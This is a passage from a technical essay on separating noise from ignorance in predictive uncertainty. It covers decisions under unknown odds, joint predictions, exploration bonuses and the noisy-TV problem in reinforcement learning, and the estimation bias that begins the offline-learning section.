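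The exact calculation passes the test because the prior matches the jar. With the same prior, the noise estimate would rise with more tosses if the jar held fair coins, and fall toward zero if it held two-headed coins. Neural networks fail in both ways, which suggests that the distinction itself is sound and the problem is their implicit priors and how training approximates the posterior. A developer with a small dataset still can't tell from the noise estimate alone whether it is too high or too low.

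## Which decisions depend on the division

Some decisions don't depend on how uncertainty divides into noise and ignorance. Suppose someone chooses an action a once, an outcome y follows, and she wants to maximise her expected utility, where u(a, y) measures how good each result is for her. If the true probabilities depend on an unknown θ, her expected utility is

E[Σ p_θ(y) u(a, y)] = Σ p̄(y) u(a, y)

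Here E is the average over the posterior and p̄ is the predictive distribution. The right-hand side depends only on p̄, so two posteriors with the same predictive distribution give the same ranking of actions, even if they differ in epistemic uncertainty.

Two bets each pay £1 for heads. The known bet uses a fair coin. The unknown bet uses a coin that nobody has tossed, and the player has a uniform prior over its bias. Each bet wins with probability 1/2, so a player who bets only once has no reason to prefer either.

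*Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (2013) relies on this argument. It recommends that a scientist who measures the strength of steel report a distribution over possible values, so that anyone who makes a later decision can combine it with their own utility function. This works for someone who uses one piece of steel, but a builder who uses ten beams from one batch also needs to know whether they are likely to be weak together.

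### Learning from the first play

Suppose the player has two plays and can switch bets after the first. If she starts with the known bet, she learns nothing and wins £1 on average over the two plays. If she starts with the unknown bet, she wins half the time. After a win, her forecast for that coin rises to 2/3, so she plays it again. After a loss it falls to 1/3, so she switches to the known bet. Her average winnings are

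1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.083

The extra 0.083 is 1/12, the variance of θ under a uniform prior, which is also the ignorance figure in the variance split. The gain from trying the unknown bet first equals Var(θ) whenever both bets win with probability m, because a win on the unknown bet raises its forecast from m to m + Var(θ)/m, and that win has probability m. The gain is 0.05 for the coin that landed heads once in two tosses, 0.0024 for the one that landed heads 50 times in 100, and 0.25 for the two-headed or two-tailed coin.

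With enough plays, she can find out which bet is better and stay with it. She then wins about 62.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for someone who never tries the unknown bet. The advantage depends on seeing the results and being free to switch. If she has to commit to one bet for both plays, either bet is worth £1.

### Ignorance shared by many outcomes

Now suppose she has to play the same bet ten times. She expects five wins with either bet, but the spread around five differs. For n plays, the variance of the number of wins N is

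Var(N) = n E[θ(1 − θ)] + n² Var(θ)

When the same coin is bet on repeatedly, the noise in separate plays is independent, so good and bad luck partly cancel. The coin's bias affects every play in the same direction, so ignorance about it doesn't cancel. Over ten plays, the variance in the number of wins is 2.5 if the coin is known to be fair. If the bias is unknown and has a uniform prior, the variance is 10, of which 1.67 comes from noise and 8.33 from ignorance about the bias. The chance of losing all ten plays is 1/1,024 for the fair coin and 1/11 for the unknown one, because the uniform prior makes every number of wins from 0 to 10 equally likely.

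The variance due to ignorance of a coin's bias grows with the square of the number of tosses, so even slight ignorance can dominate a long series. For a coin that has landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses, ignorance accounts for less than 1% of the variance of the next toss. Over the next thousand tosses, it accounts for 91% of the variance in the number of heads, and the standard deviation is 52, compared with 16 for a coin known to be fair. If ten untried coins with unrelated biases are tossed once each, the variance of the number of heads is 2.5, the same as for ten tosses of a fair coin.

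Showing any of this takes a joint prediction, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes, because a marginal prediction covers only one outcome at a time. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the known bet and 1/3 for the unknown one. The difference is again Var(θ), for the same reason that pairs of doctors' labels revealed the spread of true probabilities.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which marginal predictions lead to the wrong choice. A service recommends two of four films to a user who is equally likely to be either of two types. The goal is for the user to enjoy at least one recommended film.

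| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type enjoys it | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
| Second type enjoys it | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Marginal prediction | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

Selecting items by their marginal predictions gives C and D, but a user of either type dislikes both 13% of the time, while almost every user enjoys either A or B.

Wen and colleagues also bound the loss caused by inaccurate joint predictions. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on τ outcomes. Let d be the average KL divergence between the exact joint prediction of those outcomes and the agent's own. An agent that chooses the best action according to its own prediction then loses at most √(2d) on average. If d is 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. When τ is 1, good marginal predictions are therefore enough, which supports the argument for one-time choices.

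A decision about many outcomes doesn't always need joint predictions. *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions* (2026) points out that only the marginal averages matter if the goal is to maximise the sum of the items' expected relevance. Likewise, the difference between the two ten-play bets matters to someone whom ten losses would bankrupt, but not to someone who cares only about her average winnings.

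A system can make joint predictions without storing a separate belief about the coin. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that uncertainty about θ is equivalent to uncertainty about an endless sequence of future tosses. A network can therefore generate a toss, treat the result as data, generate the next one, and so on. If it generates ten tosses of the unknown coin this way, the variance of the number of heads is 10. The variance falls to 2.5 if the network draws every toss from its original 50% forecast, because those draws leave out the uncertainty about θ.

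*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) measured how well common methods make joint predictions. It used randomly generated networks to create yes-or-no classification problems with 1 to 1,000 training examples. The scores below are KL divergences from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | One outcome | Ten outcomes jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
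| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with randomised prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Approximate sampling from the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary ensemble was hardly better than a single network at either task. Adding randomised prior functions left the marginal score almost unchanged but improved the joint score by a quarter. This result conflicts with Wang and colleagues' earlier conclusion that joint scores add little in practice to marginal ones.

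The researchers then had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions, leaving out posterior sampling because it took too much computation. Over 50,000 steps, methods with better joint scores lost much less reward, while marginal scores had no significant correlation with lost reward. That lack of correlation is weak evidence against marginal scores, because they barely differed between the methods and so could not have explained much of the difference in reward. The problems were also artificial, though the ranking of methods stayed similar when the researchers changed the networks that generated the problems.

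### Disliking unknown odds

People may also care directly about whether they know the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws a ball from either urn, and wins £100 if the colours match. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to draw from the urn with known proportions.

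No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this preference. If it were below 1/2, the player should bet on black from that urn, and if it were above 1/2, she should bet on red. If it were exactly 1/2, the urns would be equally good. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

Disliking unknown odds differs from risk aversion, such as preferring £40 for certain to a 50% chance of £100. Expected utility can explain risk aversion by assuming that each extra pound adds less utility than the last. Risk aversion doesn't favour either urn for a single draw, because both offer a 50% chance of the same prize, but over a long series it alone favours known odds. Suppose a player's utility is the square root of her winnings. One play of either £1 bet is worth the same to her as 25p for certain, but ten plays of the known bet are worth £4.86 and ten of the unknown bet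 only £4.17. Her risk aversion and her joint prediction of the ten draws explain this preference without any special dislike of unknown odds.

In theories of ambiguity aversion, even a single decision depends on more than the predictive distribution. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed representing belief by a set of probabilities and judging each action by the worst of them. If the chance of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either colour is valued as if it had a 40% chance of winning. A later theory, by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, keeps a second-order distribution but gives extra weight to the unfavourable possibilities. For example, a player might average √θ instead of θ, where θ is the chance of winning. If she considered all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, she would treat the bet like one with a known 44% chance.

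Whether this attitude is rational is still disputed. Howard Raiffa objected that a player can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name. Her chance of winning is then 50% whatever the unknown urn contains, so she has no reason to avoid that urn. One reply is that once the coin has chosen red, she again has a bet with unknown odds. But a player who reasons this way may accept a plan before the toss and want to abandon it afterwards. Avoiding unknown odds also prevents a player from learning about them. In the two-play example, avoiding the untried coin lowers the expected payoff by 0.083, and someone who judges that coin by the worst possible bias never tries it.

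Defenders reply that when there is almost no evidence, nothing justifies a precise probability, and the 50% comes only from the choice of prior. The preference also persists after reflection. Ellsberg reported that even Leonard Savage showed it when tested, although it violates his own axioms. A designer can use the division without settling this argument, because learning and shared ignorance also matter under ordinary expected utility.

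### Noise and ignorance over a whole run

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions in a run, and each can change the situation it faces next. Let G be the return and V the value, which depends on which model M of the environment is true. The variance split becomes

Var(G) = E[Var(G | M)] + Var(V)

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, explains aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with two experiments. In the first, someone runs the same policy many times in one environment, and the returns differ because of chance. In the second, she draws several environments from the posterior and averages many runs of the policy in each. The averages differ because she doesn't know which environment is the real one.

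Suppose an agent wins £100 if it passes two gates in a row. Its chance of passing is either 0.6 or 0.7 at the first gate and either 0.4 or 0.5 at the second, and it considers the four combinations equally likely. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) uses these chances in a toy example. The expected winnings are £24, £28, £30 or £35, depending on the combination, with a standard deviation of about £4. The actual return is always £0 or £100, with a standard deviation of about £45. Uncertainty about the chances therefore makes up less than 1% of the variance of the return, but it is the only part that more practice can remove.

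### What distributional reinforcement learning measures

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos popularised in 2017, estimates the whole distribution of each action's returns, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the average. It uses the fact that the return is the immediate reward plus the return from the next situation.

For the two gates, the method would learn that the agent wins £100 about 29% of the time and nothing otherwise. After a million games, the spread of this distribution would still be about £45, although the agent's estimate of the value would be almost exact. The early papers called this distribution the "value distribution", which blurred the difference between the spread of returns and uncertainty about the value. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) credits Rowland and colleagues with the clearer name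 "return distribution".

Osband and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper on randomised prior functions that confusing aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty can make an agent choose badly even when it knows all the odds. Suppose one action pays £1 half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always pays 90p. A common exploration rule is to draw a plausible value for each action and take the action with the highest draw. If the agent draws from its beliefs about the average payoffs, which it knows are 50p and 90p, it always takes the 90p. If it draws from the return distributions instead, it takes the random action half the time and loses an average of 20p per play, no matter how long it plays.

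When data are scarce, the learned spread isn't a reliable measure of noise. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) points out that for unfamiliar inputs, the spread also includes error due to epistemic uncertainty.

The same mathematical tools can measure ignorance if they are applied to values instead of returns. In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) average out the noise within each plausible model and learn the distribution of the resulting values. For the two gates, this gives the four values from £24 to £35 instead of the two possible returns.

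### Carrying ignorance back from later steps

An agent can rarely list every plausible model and calculate its value in each, so researchers look for equations they can solve backward, one step at a time. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) derives a simple one for noise in a known model, in which the variance of the return from one state equals the variance of the next state's value plus the average variance of the return from that next state.

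In their paper on epistemic variance, Luis and colleagues give a similar equation for ignorance. Without discounting of later rewards, the variance U of the value in state s is

U(s) = u(s) + Σ p̄(s′ | s) U(s′)

u(s) = Var_p̄[V̄(s′)] − E[Var_p(V(s′))]

Here s′ is the next state, p̄ is the transition distribution averaged over the posterior, and V̄ is the average value. The first term of u(s) is the total uncertainty about the next state's average value. The second is the noise in the next state's value, averaged over the plausible models. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the local contribution of epistemic uncertainty.

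For the two gates, the calculation starts at the end:

1. At the second gate, the total variance is 100² × 0.45 × 0.55 = 2,475 and the average noise is 2,450. The difference is 25, which is the variance of the two possible values, £40 and £50.
2. At the first gate, the total variance is 45² × 0.65 × 0.35 = 460.69 and the average noise is 461.25, so u is −0.56.
3. The agent reaches the second gate 65% of the time on average, so U at the first gate is −0.56 + 0.65 × 25 = 15.7. This matches the variance of the four values.

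The negative contribution corrects an error in an earlier equation by Zhou and colleagues, which has a local term of 5.06 at the first gate and gives a total of 21.3, 36% too high. If the value at the second gate were £5 higher or lower, the value at the start would change by about £3.25, because the agent reaches the second gate only 65% of the time. The variance at the second gate should therefore be multiplied by about 0.65², but the earlier equation multiplies it by 0.65 and so counts some of the luck at the first gate as ignorance.

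The new equation is exact only if the agent never returns to a state within a run and its beliefs about the odds in different states are independent. Luis and colleagues consider the first condition harmless, because including the time in each state makes every visit new. But if the same unknown odds apply at every time, the second condition fails. For ten plays of the unknown bet, the variance of the value is 8.33. The equation would treat the ten plays as having ten unrelated biases and give 0.83, a tenth of the correct variance.

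The estimates can still be useful when the conditions don't hold. For example, in a seven-room maze where the agent could re-enter rooms, the method lost less reward than its competitors over 5,000 runs.

The version for neural networks is less exact. Luis and colleagues found that the local terms were often around 0.001, too small for a network to learn well, so they used the variance of an ensemble's values at each step instead. That variance already includes ignorance about later steps, so some of it is counted repeatedly. With exact values for the two gates, this would give 15.7 + 0.65 × 25 = 31.9, twice the correct figure. They describe the result as an upper bound.

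Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* that such estimates are still brittle, and attribute this partly to the fixed random networks in randomised prior functions. When an agent learns values step by step, the trainable network has to fit both the reward and the difference between the fixed network's outputs in the next state and the current one. This difference is unrelated to the task but acts like extra noise in the reward, which carries over into later estimates.

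To fix this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues use three trainable networks. One learns the average value from the rewards alone, another learns to cancel g wherever there are data, and the third carries whatever is left of g back from later states. In a simulated task with a pole on a moving cart, the new estimates were better at identifying unfamiliar states and matched the actual errors in value more closely. For exploration, however, they found it more effective to carry back the absolute size of the remainder. The result then measures how much novelty the agent can reach, rather than the posterior spread of values.

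### Using both kinds in one policy

A designer may want a system to treat noise and ignorance differently. Depeweg and colleagues give each its own weight in a penalty, then add up the penalties from every step. Because they add standard deviations step by step, the choice of weights matters even to someone who dislikes both kinds of uncertainty equally. With both weights at 1, ten plays of either the known or the unknown bet receive a penalty of 5, since each play has a standard deviation of 0.5. But the standard deviation of the total is 1.6 for the known bet and 3.2 for the unknown one. With a weight of 1 on ignorance and 0 on noise, the penalty is 0 for the known bet and 2.9 for the unknown one, which equals the standard deviation of the unknown bet's expected total.

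Clements and colleagues use the two kinds for opposite purposes. Their agent avoids actions with noisy returns but tries actions it knows little about. Two auxiliary networks each estimate the quantiles of the return, the levels that the return stays below with given probabilities. The agent then chooses an action in four steps:

1. It calculates the covariance between the two networks' estimates across the quantiles, which is how far they rise together from low quantiles to high ones, and uses this as the noise.
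2. It uses the disagreement between the networks about each quantile as the ignorance.
3. It lowers each action's estimated value in proportion to the noise.
4. It adds a random amount that tends to be larger where ignorance is larger, and takes the action with the highest result.

In one experiment, an agent crossed a small map with a cliff. The route along the edge earned 4.8 points on average, but at each step there the wind had a 5% chance of knocking the agent off. The safe route always earned 4. With a noise penalty of 0.5 times the standard deviation of the points earned, the safe route is better if the risky route's standard deviation exceeds 1.6. Agents with this penalty learned to take the safe route, and those without it kept taking the risky one. A third version used the spread from a single network as its noise estimate. It overestimated the noise, took longer to find the safe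 route, and fell more often during training.

Unlike the usual variance split, this one compares the networks quantile by quantile. For the earlier pair of models with the same mean but variances of 1 and 9, the usual split gives 5 for noise and 0 for ignorance. If both models predict normal distributions, this split gives 4 for noise and 1 for ignorance, on average over random draws of the two networks. It therefore counts uncertainty about the noise level as ignorance, as the entropy split does. Its main weakness is in tasks with many steps because, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge, it measures ignorance about the one-step learning target, not about the total return. An action can therefore look familiar even if it leads to unfamiliar situations later.

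The right amount of caution may also change during training. In *DRL-ORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with an agent that balances a pole and judges actions by the average of their worst returns. Raising the share of returns it considered from the worst 10% to the worst 90%, then lowering it back to 10%, worked better than any fixed share they tried. They had set this schedule by hand for that one task, so they propose using an ensemble's disagreement to adjust caution automatically for each action.

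## Exploring what is unknown rather than what is random

An agent that seldom receives a reward needs some other reason to try new things. One common approach rewards it for surprise. The agent learns to predict what it will observe after each action, and earns more when the prediction is worse:

r = −ln p(x′ | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a is the action and x′ is the next observation. Developers often use the squared error instead. Predictions tend to be worst in places the agent has rarely visited, so this reward encourages the agent to go there. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, using surprise as the only reward and ignoring the game score. Their best version still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games.

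### The noisy TV

A reward for surprise doesn't distinguish randomness from the agent's lack of knowledge. Suppose an agent with this reward can toss a coin it knows to be fair, or one that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. The first toss of either coin gives a reward of 0.693 nats. Further tosses of the second coin give no reward, because the agent now knows how it lands, but every toss of the fair coin gives another 0.693 nats. After a hundred tosses of each, the fair coin has given a hundred times as much reward, so the agent learns to keep tossing it.

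The noisy-TV problem is named after a screen that shows unpredictable images. Burda and colleagues put a TV in a simulated 3D maze and let the agent control it. The TV drastically slowed learning, although some runs still succeeded. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a TV that is already on from one that the agent can switch on. An agent can deal with the first kind by predicting only the features of an observation that its actions affect. This doesn't work for the second kind, because the agent's actions affect what is on the screen.

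The problem can also arise without anyone adding a TV. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives around a maze robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* that a curious agent repeatedly drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite that exploded at unpredictable times. It also scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car, so its high score was not evidence that it was exploring.

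### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network with two outputs, a prediction x̂ and a variance σ̂², using the Gaussian loss described earlier. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted noise, averaged over the parts of the observation:

r = (x′ − x̂)² − η σ̂²

The developer chooses the weight η. For the fair coin, the squared error is always 0.25 and the correct variance is also 0.25, so the reward is zero when η = 1.

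They tested this in mazes of four and six rooms, where one action did nothing except fill about half of the next observation with random values. An ordinary curious agent visited far fewer places when this action was available, but the agent that subtracted noise was hardly affected. Without the noisy action, the two agents explored about equally well. This is good evidence that the subtraction helped by dealing with noise, not by making the agent explore more in general.

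The method also did best in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when one action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Without that action, two methods that don't predict pixels did better. One of them, random network distillation, trains a network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent where the copy is poor. The second network always gives the same output for the same image, so the target contains no noise. The agent still got stuck on the photographs, apparently because the collection was large enough to keep supplying new ones.

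The subtraction can remove the reward for patterns the agent could still learn to predict, because training moves the predicted variance toward the average squared error, whatever causes the error. Once the two match, the average reward at η = 1 is zero. If the network treats a difficult but regular pattern as noise, as happened with Seitzer and colleagues' sine curve, the agent is no longer rewarded for studying it. In the two video games, η was 2, so noise whose variance the network had learned reduced the agent's reward. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which an exploring agent seeks out.

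Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from the goal of reducing a model's total error over everything the agent has seen. If later improvements count as much as early ones, most terms in the sum cancel, and the reward for each step becomes

r = error now − error on the same transition after training

A second network, the critic, estimates the last term, the error that will remain after training. If the error is 0.5 and training will remove it, the reward is 0.5. If the outcome is random and the error will stay at 0.5, the reward is zero. Two proposals that Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 1991 are special cases. One rewards the raw error, which assumes that the final error is zero. The other rewards the latest improvement, which uses the error after one more update to approximate the final error.

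The final error also includes anything the model is too simple to learn, so the agent ignores that too. In a small grid world with both learnable and random transitions, this reward produced a more accurate model in less time than raw error, visit counts or random network distillation. The agents trained the same kind of model and differed only in their reward, so the reward must account for the gain. However, the critic learns from the error just after each update, which exceeds the final error until the model has learned the transition. Its early estimates of the final error can therefore be too high, and the agent may neglect things it could learn.

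### Rules that use ignorance alone

Other methods start from a belief about the value of each option and explore according to how spread out that belief is, so they don't need to estimate the noise and remove it. Suppose options A and B each pay either £1 or nothing. A has paid in 3 of 5 trials and B in 1 of 2. With a uniform prior, the belief about A's chance of paying has a mean of 0.571 and a standard deviation of 0.175. For B, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224.

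Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, chooses between them as follows:

1. The agent draws a possible chance of paying for each option from its posterior. Suppose it draws 0.52 for A and 0.66 for B.
2. It plays the option with the higher draw, which here is B.
3. It updates its belief about B. The mean rises to 0.6 if B pays and falls to 0.4 if it doesn't.

Over all possible draws, the agent plays B 40% of the time, which matches the probability, given the data, that B is the better option. After this round, this probability rises to 55% if B gave a reward and falls to 26% if it didn't. With more trials, the agent's beliefs about both options narrow and it settles on the better one.

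Sampling from the return distributions instead, the mistake described earlier, doesn't have this effect, because their spread comes from noise and doesn't shrink.

An upper confidence bound adds a bonus to each option's estimated mean payoff, based on how uncertain the agent is about that mean, and the agent plays the option with the highest total. With a bonus of two standard deviations, A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.95, so the agent plays B. If B fails to pay, its score drops to 0.80 and the agent switches to A. The bonus has to shrink as the agent learns. If it were two standard deviations of the payoff, an option paying £1 half the time would always score £1.50, and the agent would keep choosing it over a guaranteed 90p.

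Noise can still slow both rules down. Suppose payoffs can be any number, and the belief about an option's average payoff starts with a variance of 1. Reducing that variance to 0.01 takes 99 observations if the noise has a variance of 1, but 891 if it has a variance of 9. The agent eventually moves on, but until then it keeps returning to the noisy option because it is still uncertain about the average payoff.

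Information-directed sampling, developed by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy, also considers how much an observation would teach. For each option, the agent estimates how much reward it expects to lose by not playing the best one, squares that loss, and divides it by the information it expects to gain. It then picks the option, or random mixture of options, with the lowest ratio. Kirschner and Krause adapted the rule in 2018 to options with different amounts of noise. If the belief about an option's average payoff is normal with variance v, and the noise has variance σ², one observation gives

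information = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

With v = 1, this is 0.347 nats if the noise variance is 1 and 0.053 nats if it is 9. If the two options have the same mean and the same v, Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds treat them alike, while information-directed sampling favours the less noisy one. It can also choose an action that is certain not to be the best, such as reading a sign that pays nothing but reveals which of two machines pays more. An agent using either of the other two rules would never read the sign. However, information-directed sampling requires a good estimate of the noise as well as of the agent's epistemic uncertainty.

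### Four estimators in the same agent

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compared sampling based on epistemic uncertainty with sampling based on aleatoric uncertainty in neural networks. The base model was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action but not its uncertainty. Four uncertainty estimators were added to it, one at a time: dropout, an ensemble, an evidential network that uses estimated density, and deep kernel learning, in which a network's features feed a Gaussian process. Each setting was trained five times, on tasks that involved balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

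Every agent first trained with the same simple exploration rule, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. The four agents learned at similar speeds, though the ensemble had trouble keeping a high reward in CartPole. Only the evidential network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell during training. The other three estimates rose or failed to settle. For the ensemble, this may be partly because the estimated values grow as the agent improves, which leaves more room for its members to disagree.

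Next, the agents chose actions by sampling from either the epistemic distribution, which is Thompson sampling, or the aleatoric one. Deep kernel learning doesn't separate the two, so only the other three methods could be tested both ways. All three learned significantly faster with epistemic sampling, while aleatoric sampling gave low and unstable rewards. Epistemic sampling also led to fewer finished episodes in CartPole and LunarLander, which Charpentier and colleagues count as an advantage because each finished episode meant a failure and a restart.

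The ensemble and dropout therefore explored well even though their estimates of epistemic uncertainty didn't shrink. An ensemble can act well as long as its networks rank the best action highest, which they can do while still assigning it different values.

To test whether the agents could recognise unfamiliar inputs, the researchers replaced the observations with random noise. The evidential network and deep kernel learning detected the noise very well, but dropout and the ensemble did poorly. The researchers also disturbed the observations, the actions and the physics. Under these disturbances, agents that had all trained with the simple exploration rule received more reward when they sampled from the epistemic distribution than from the aleatoric one. None of the four estimators reliably flagged disturbed actions.

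The comparison shows that estimated noise is a bad guide to action, but it is weaker evidence about real noise. The usual versions of CartPole and Acrobot follow deterministic physics once an episode has begun, so much of the noise the networks estimated must have come from varying starting positions, changing policies and the networks' own errors. The researchers also didn't match the amount of randomness in the two kinds of sampling, so aleatoric sampling may have done worse partly because it made the agents act more randomly.

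### Separation or simply more exploration

To show that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps, an experiment would have to compare a bonus for ignorance with an equally large bonus for total uncertainty in a noisy environment, because without noise the two bonuses are the same. Total uncertainty can also work well when most of it is ignorance. PILCO, a method that learns to control mechanical systems from very few trials, evaluates policies by their total uncertainty. Lines (2019), in *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration*, found that when PILCO was learning efficiently, ignorance made up a large share of the uncertainty about the cost of the policies it chose.

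Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, point out a problem with simply adding a bonus for ignorance. When the agent knows little, its estimate of the reward is unreliable too, and the bonus does nothing to correct that. They use a weighted average instead:

r = (1 − w) × estimated reward + w × ignorance

The weight w is the agent's current ignorance divided by its maximum. Suppose the ignorance is 0.8, the maximum is 1, and the estimated reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The sum of the reward and the ignorance then rises from 1.0 to 1.4, but their weighted average rises only from 0.68 to 0.76. Early errors in the estimated reward therefore have less effect on what the agent does. Ma and Lee prove that, for suitable priors, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows nearly as slowly as any algorithm can guarantee.

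They tested the method on two small standard problems, Chain and Loop, with 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. In Chain, actions sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect, while Loop is deterministic.

| Method | Average return in Chain | Average return in Loop |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| Thompson sampling over whole models | 3,158 | 377 |
| Added bonus based on the posterior variance | 3,465 | not reported |
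| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

EUBRL scored 13% higher than the agent with no bonus in Chain and 70% higher in Loop. But in Chain its lead over the added variance bonus was only 8 points, less than the standard error of either result. An agent whose bonus depended only on how often it had tried each action scored 3,462. Most of the gain in Chain therefore came from a bonus that shrinks with experience. Loop has no noise, so the gain there can't come from ignoring noise. Ma and Lee didn't test a bonus for total uncertainty.

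EUBRL did better on larger problems. One version solved every run of DeepSea, a noisy task in which the agent must make a long series of correct moves to reach a reward. In another task, using mutual information instead of variance made the agent explore more. It took slightly more steps but succeeded most often.

Ma and Lee also describe two ways the method can fail. First, if the prior is confidently wrong about two options, the agent may keep choosing the worse one indefinitely. Second, under a common prior, the estimated ignorance about the reward depends on how much the observed rewards vary. If they hardly vary, this estimate can shrink too quickly, and the guarantee no longer holds.

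For larger problems with neural networks, Diaz-Bone and colleagues developed DEVOTE, an algorithm that adds two changes to the three-network method described earlier. The first is a prior that keeps epistemic uncertainty high far from the data, which ordinary random networks often fail to do. The second is to regularly mix some of the networks' weights with new random ones. This helps because the most rewarding places to explore keep changing as the agent learns, and networks trained on such a moving target can lose their ability to adapt.

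Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four other methods, using five runs per task. With no task reward, it covered more of a spiral maze and more of a simulated cheetah's possible speeds than the others, and matched the best on DeepSea. With a task reward, it earned the most in a maze for a four-legged robot and in a task where an arm lifts and places an object. Removing one component at a time showed that the weight mixing mattered most in the spiral maze, while the prior and the way of carrying ignorance back mattered more for the cheetah. These comparisons show which ways of estimating ignorance work best, but not what is gained by leaving noise out, because none adds a source of noise or rewards total uncertainty.

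### Asking an expert and running a power grid

An agent may respond to uncertainty by asking for help. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. During training, the car requested advice from an expert controller when its estimate of either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty was high compared with recent values. It then followed the expert for five steps and drove alone for at least the next five.

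In fairly dense traffic, advice raised the success rate from 67.0% to 73.5%, and in the densest traffic from 55.3% to 60.7%. When each request brought only one step of advice, the rates were 67.3% and 52.7%, so the gain depended on following the expert for longer. The researchers didn't test requests triggered by epistemic uncertainty alone, by aleatoric uncertainty alone or at random, so the results don't show whether the two estimates helped choose the right moments to ask.

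Noise can be a good reason for an agent to ask an expert for help, although it is a bad reason to explore. In the study by Abouelazm and colleagues, the expert knew where every vehicle was, including those hidden from the car's sensors. It could therefore tell whether a car was about to come round a blind corner, which may be noise to the agent. After training, they also used the noise estimate alone to make the car brake to a stop when the estimate was unusually high, which raised the success rate in fairly dense traffic to 76%.

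Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trains an agent to control a simulated power grid, using epistemic uncertainty for an upper-confidence bonus during training and aleatoric uncertainty as a measure of operating risk. The agent visited more kinds of grid conditions than one that explored by adding random noise of a fixed size to its actions, and a larger share of those conditions were safe. It also finished with a higher reward and fewer violations of the grid's limits than six other learning methods. Both the amount and the direction of exploration differed between the agents, and Zhang didn't test a bonus for total uncertainty.

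After training, the agent hands control to a conventional optimiser when its estimated ignorance exceeds a threshold. At one threshold it did so in 75.8% of the test episodes, which removed 94.0% of the excess cost from violated limits in the most serious cases. At a higher threshold it handed over 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of that cost. Handing over the same shares of episodes at random would have removed about 76% and 62% on average, so the ignorance estimate helped identify the cases where the agent needed replacing.

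## Learning a policy from a fixed record

A hospital may have years of treatment records, but it can't let a half-trained system experiment on patients. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such a record alone. An agent that explores will soon try an action whose value it overestimates, and the outcome will reveal the error. With a fixed record, nothing corrects the error during training, so it remains when the policy is put into use.

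### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose a record covers ten actions that all have a true value of 0, and single rewards vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the record has four trials of each action, the average rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1/√4, or 0.5. A policy that takes the action with the highest average picks the one whose value is most overestimated. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen action appears to be worth about 0.77. With 100 trials of each action, it appears to be worth only 0.15, because the extra trials reduce the epistemic uncertainty about each action's value, although the noise in a single reward is unchanged.

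An uneven record makes things worse. If nine of the actions have 100 trials each and the tenth has one, the tenth has the highest average 44% of the time, and it then appears to be worth about 0.9.

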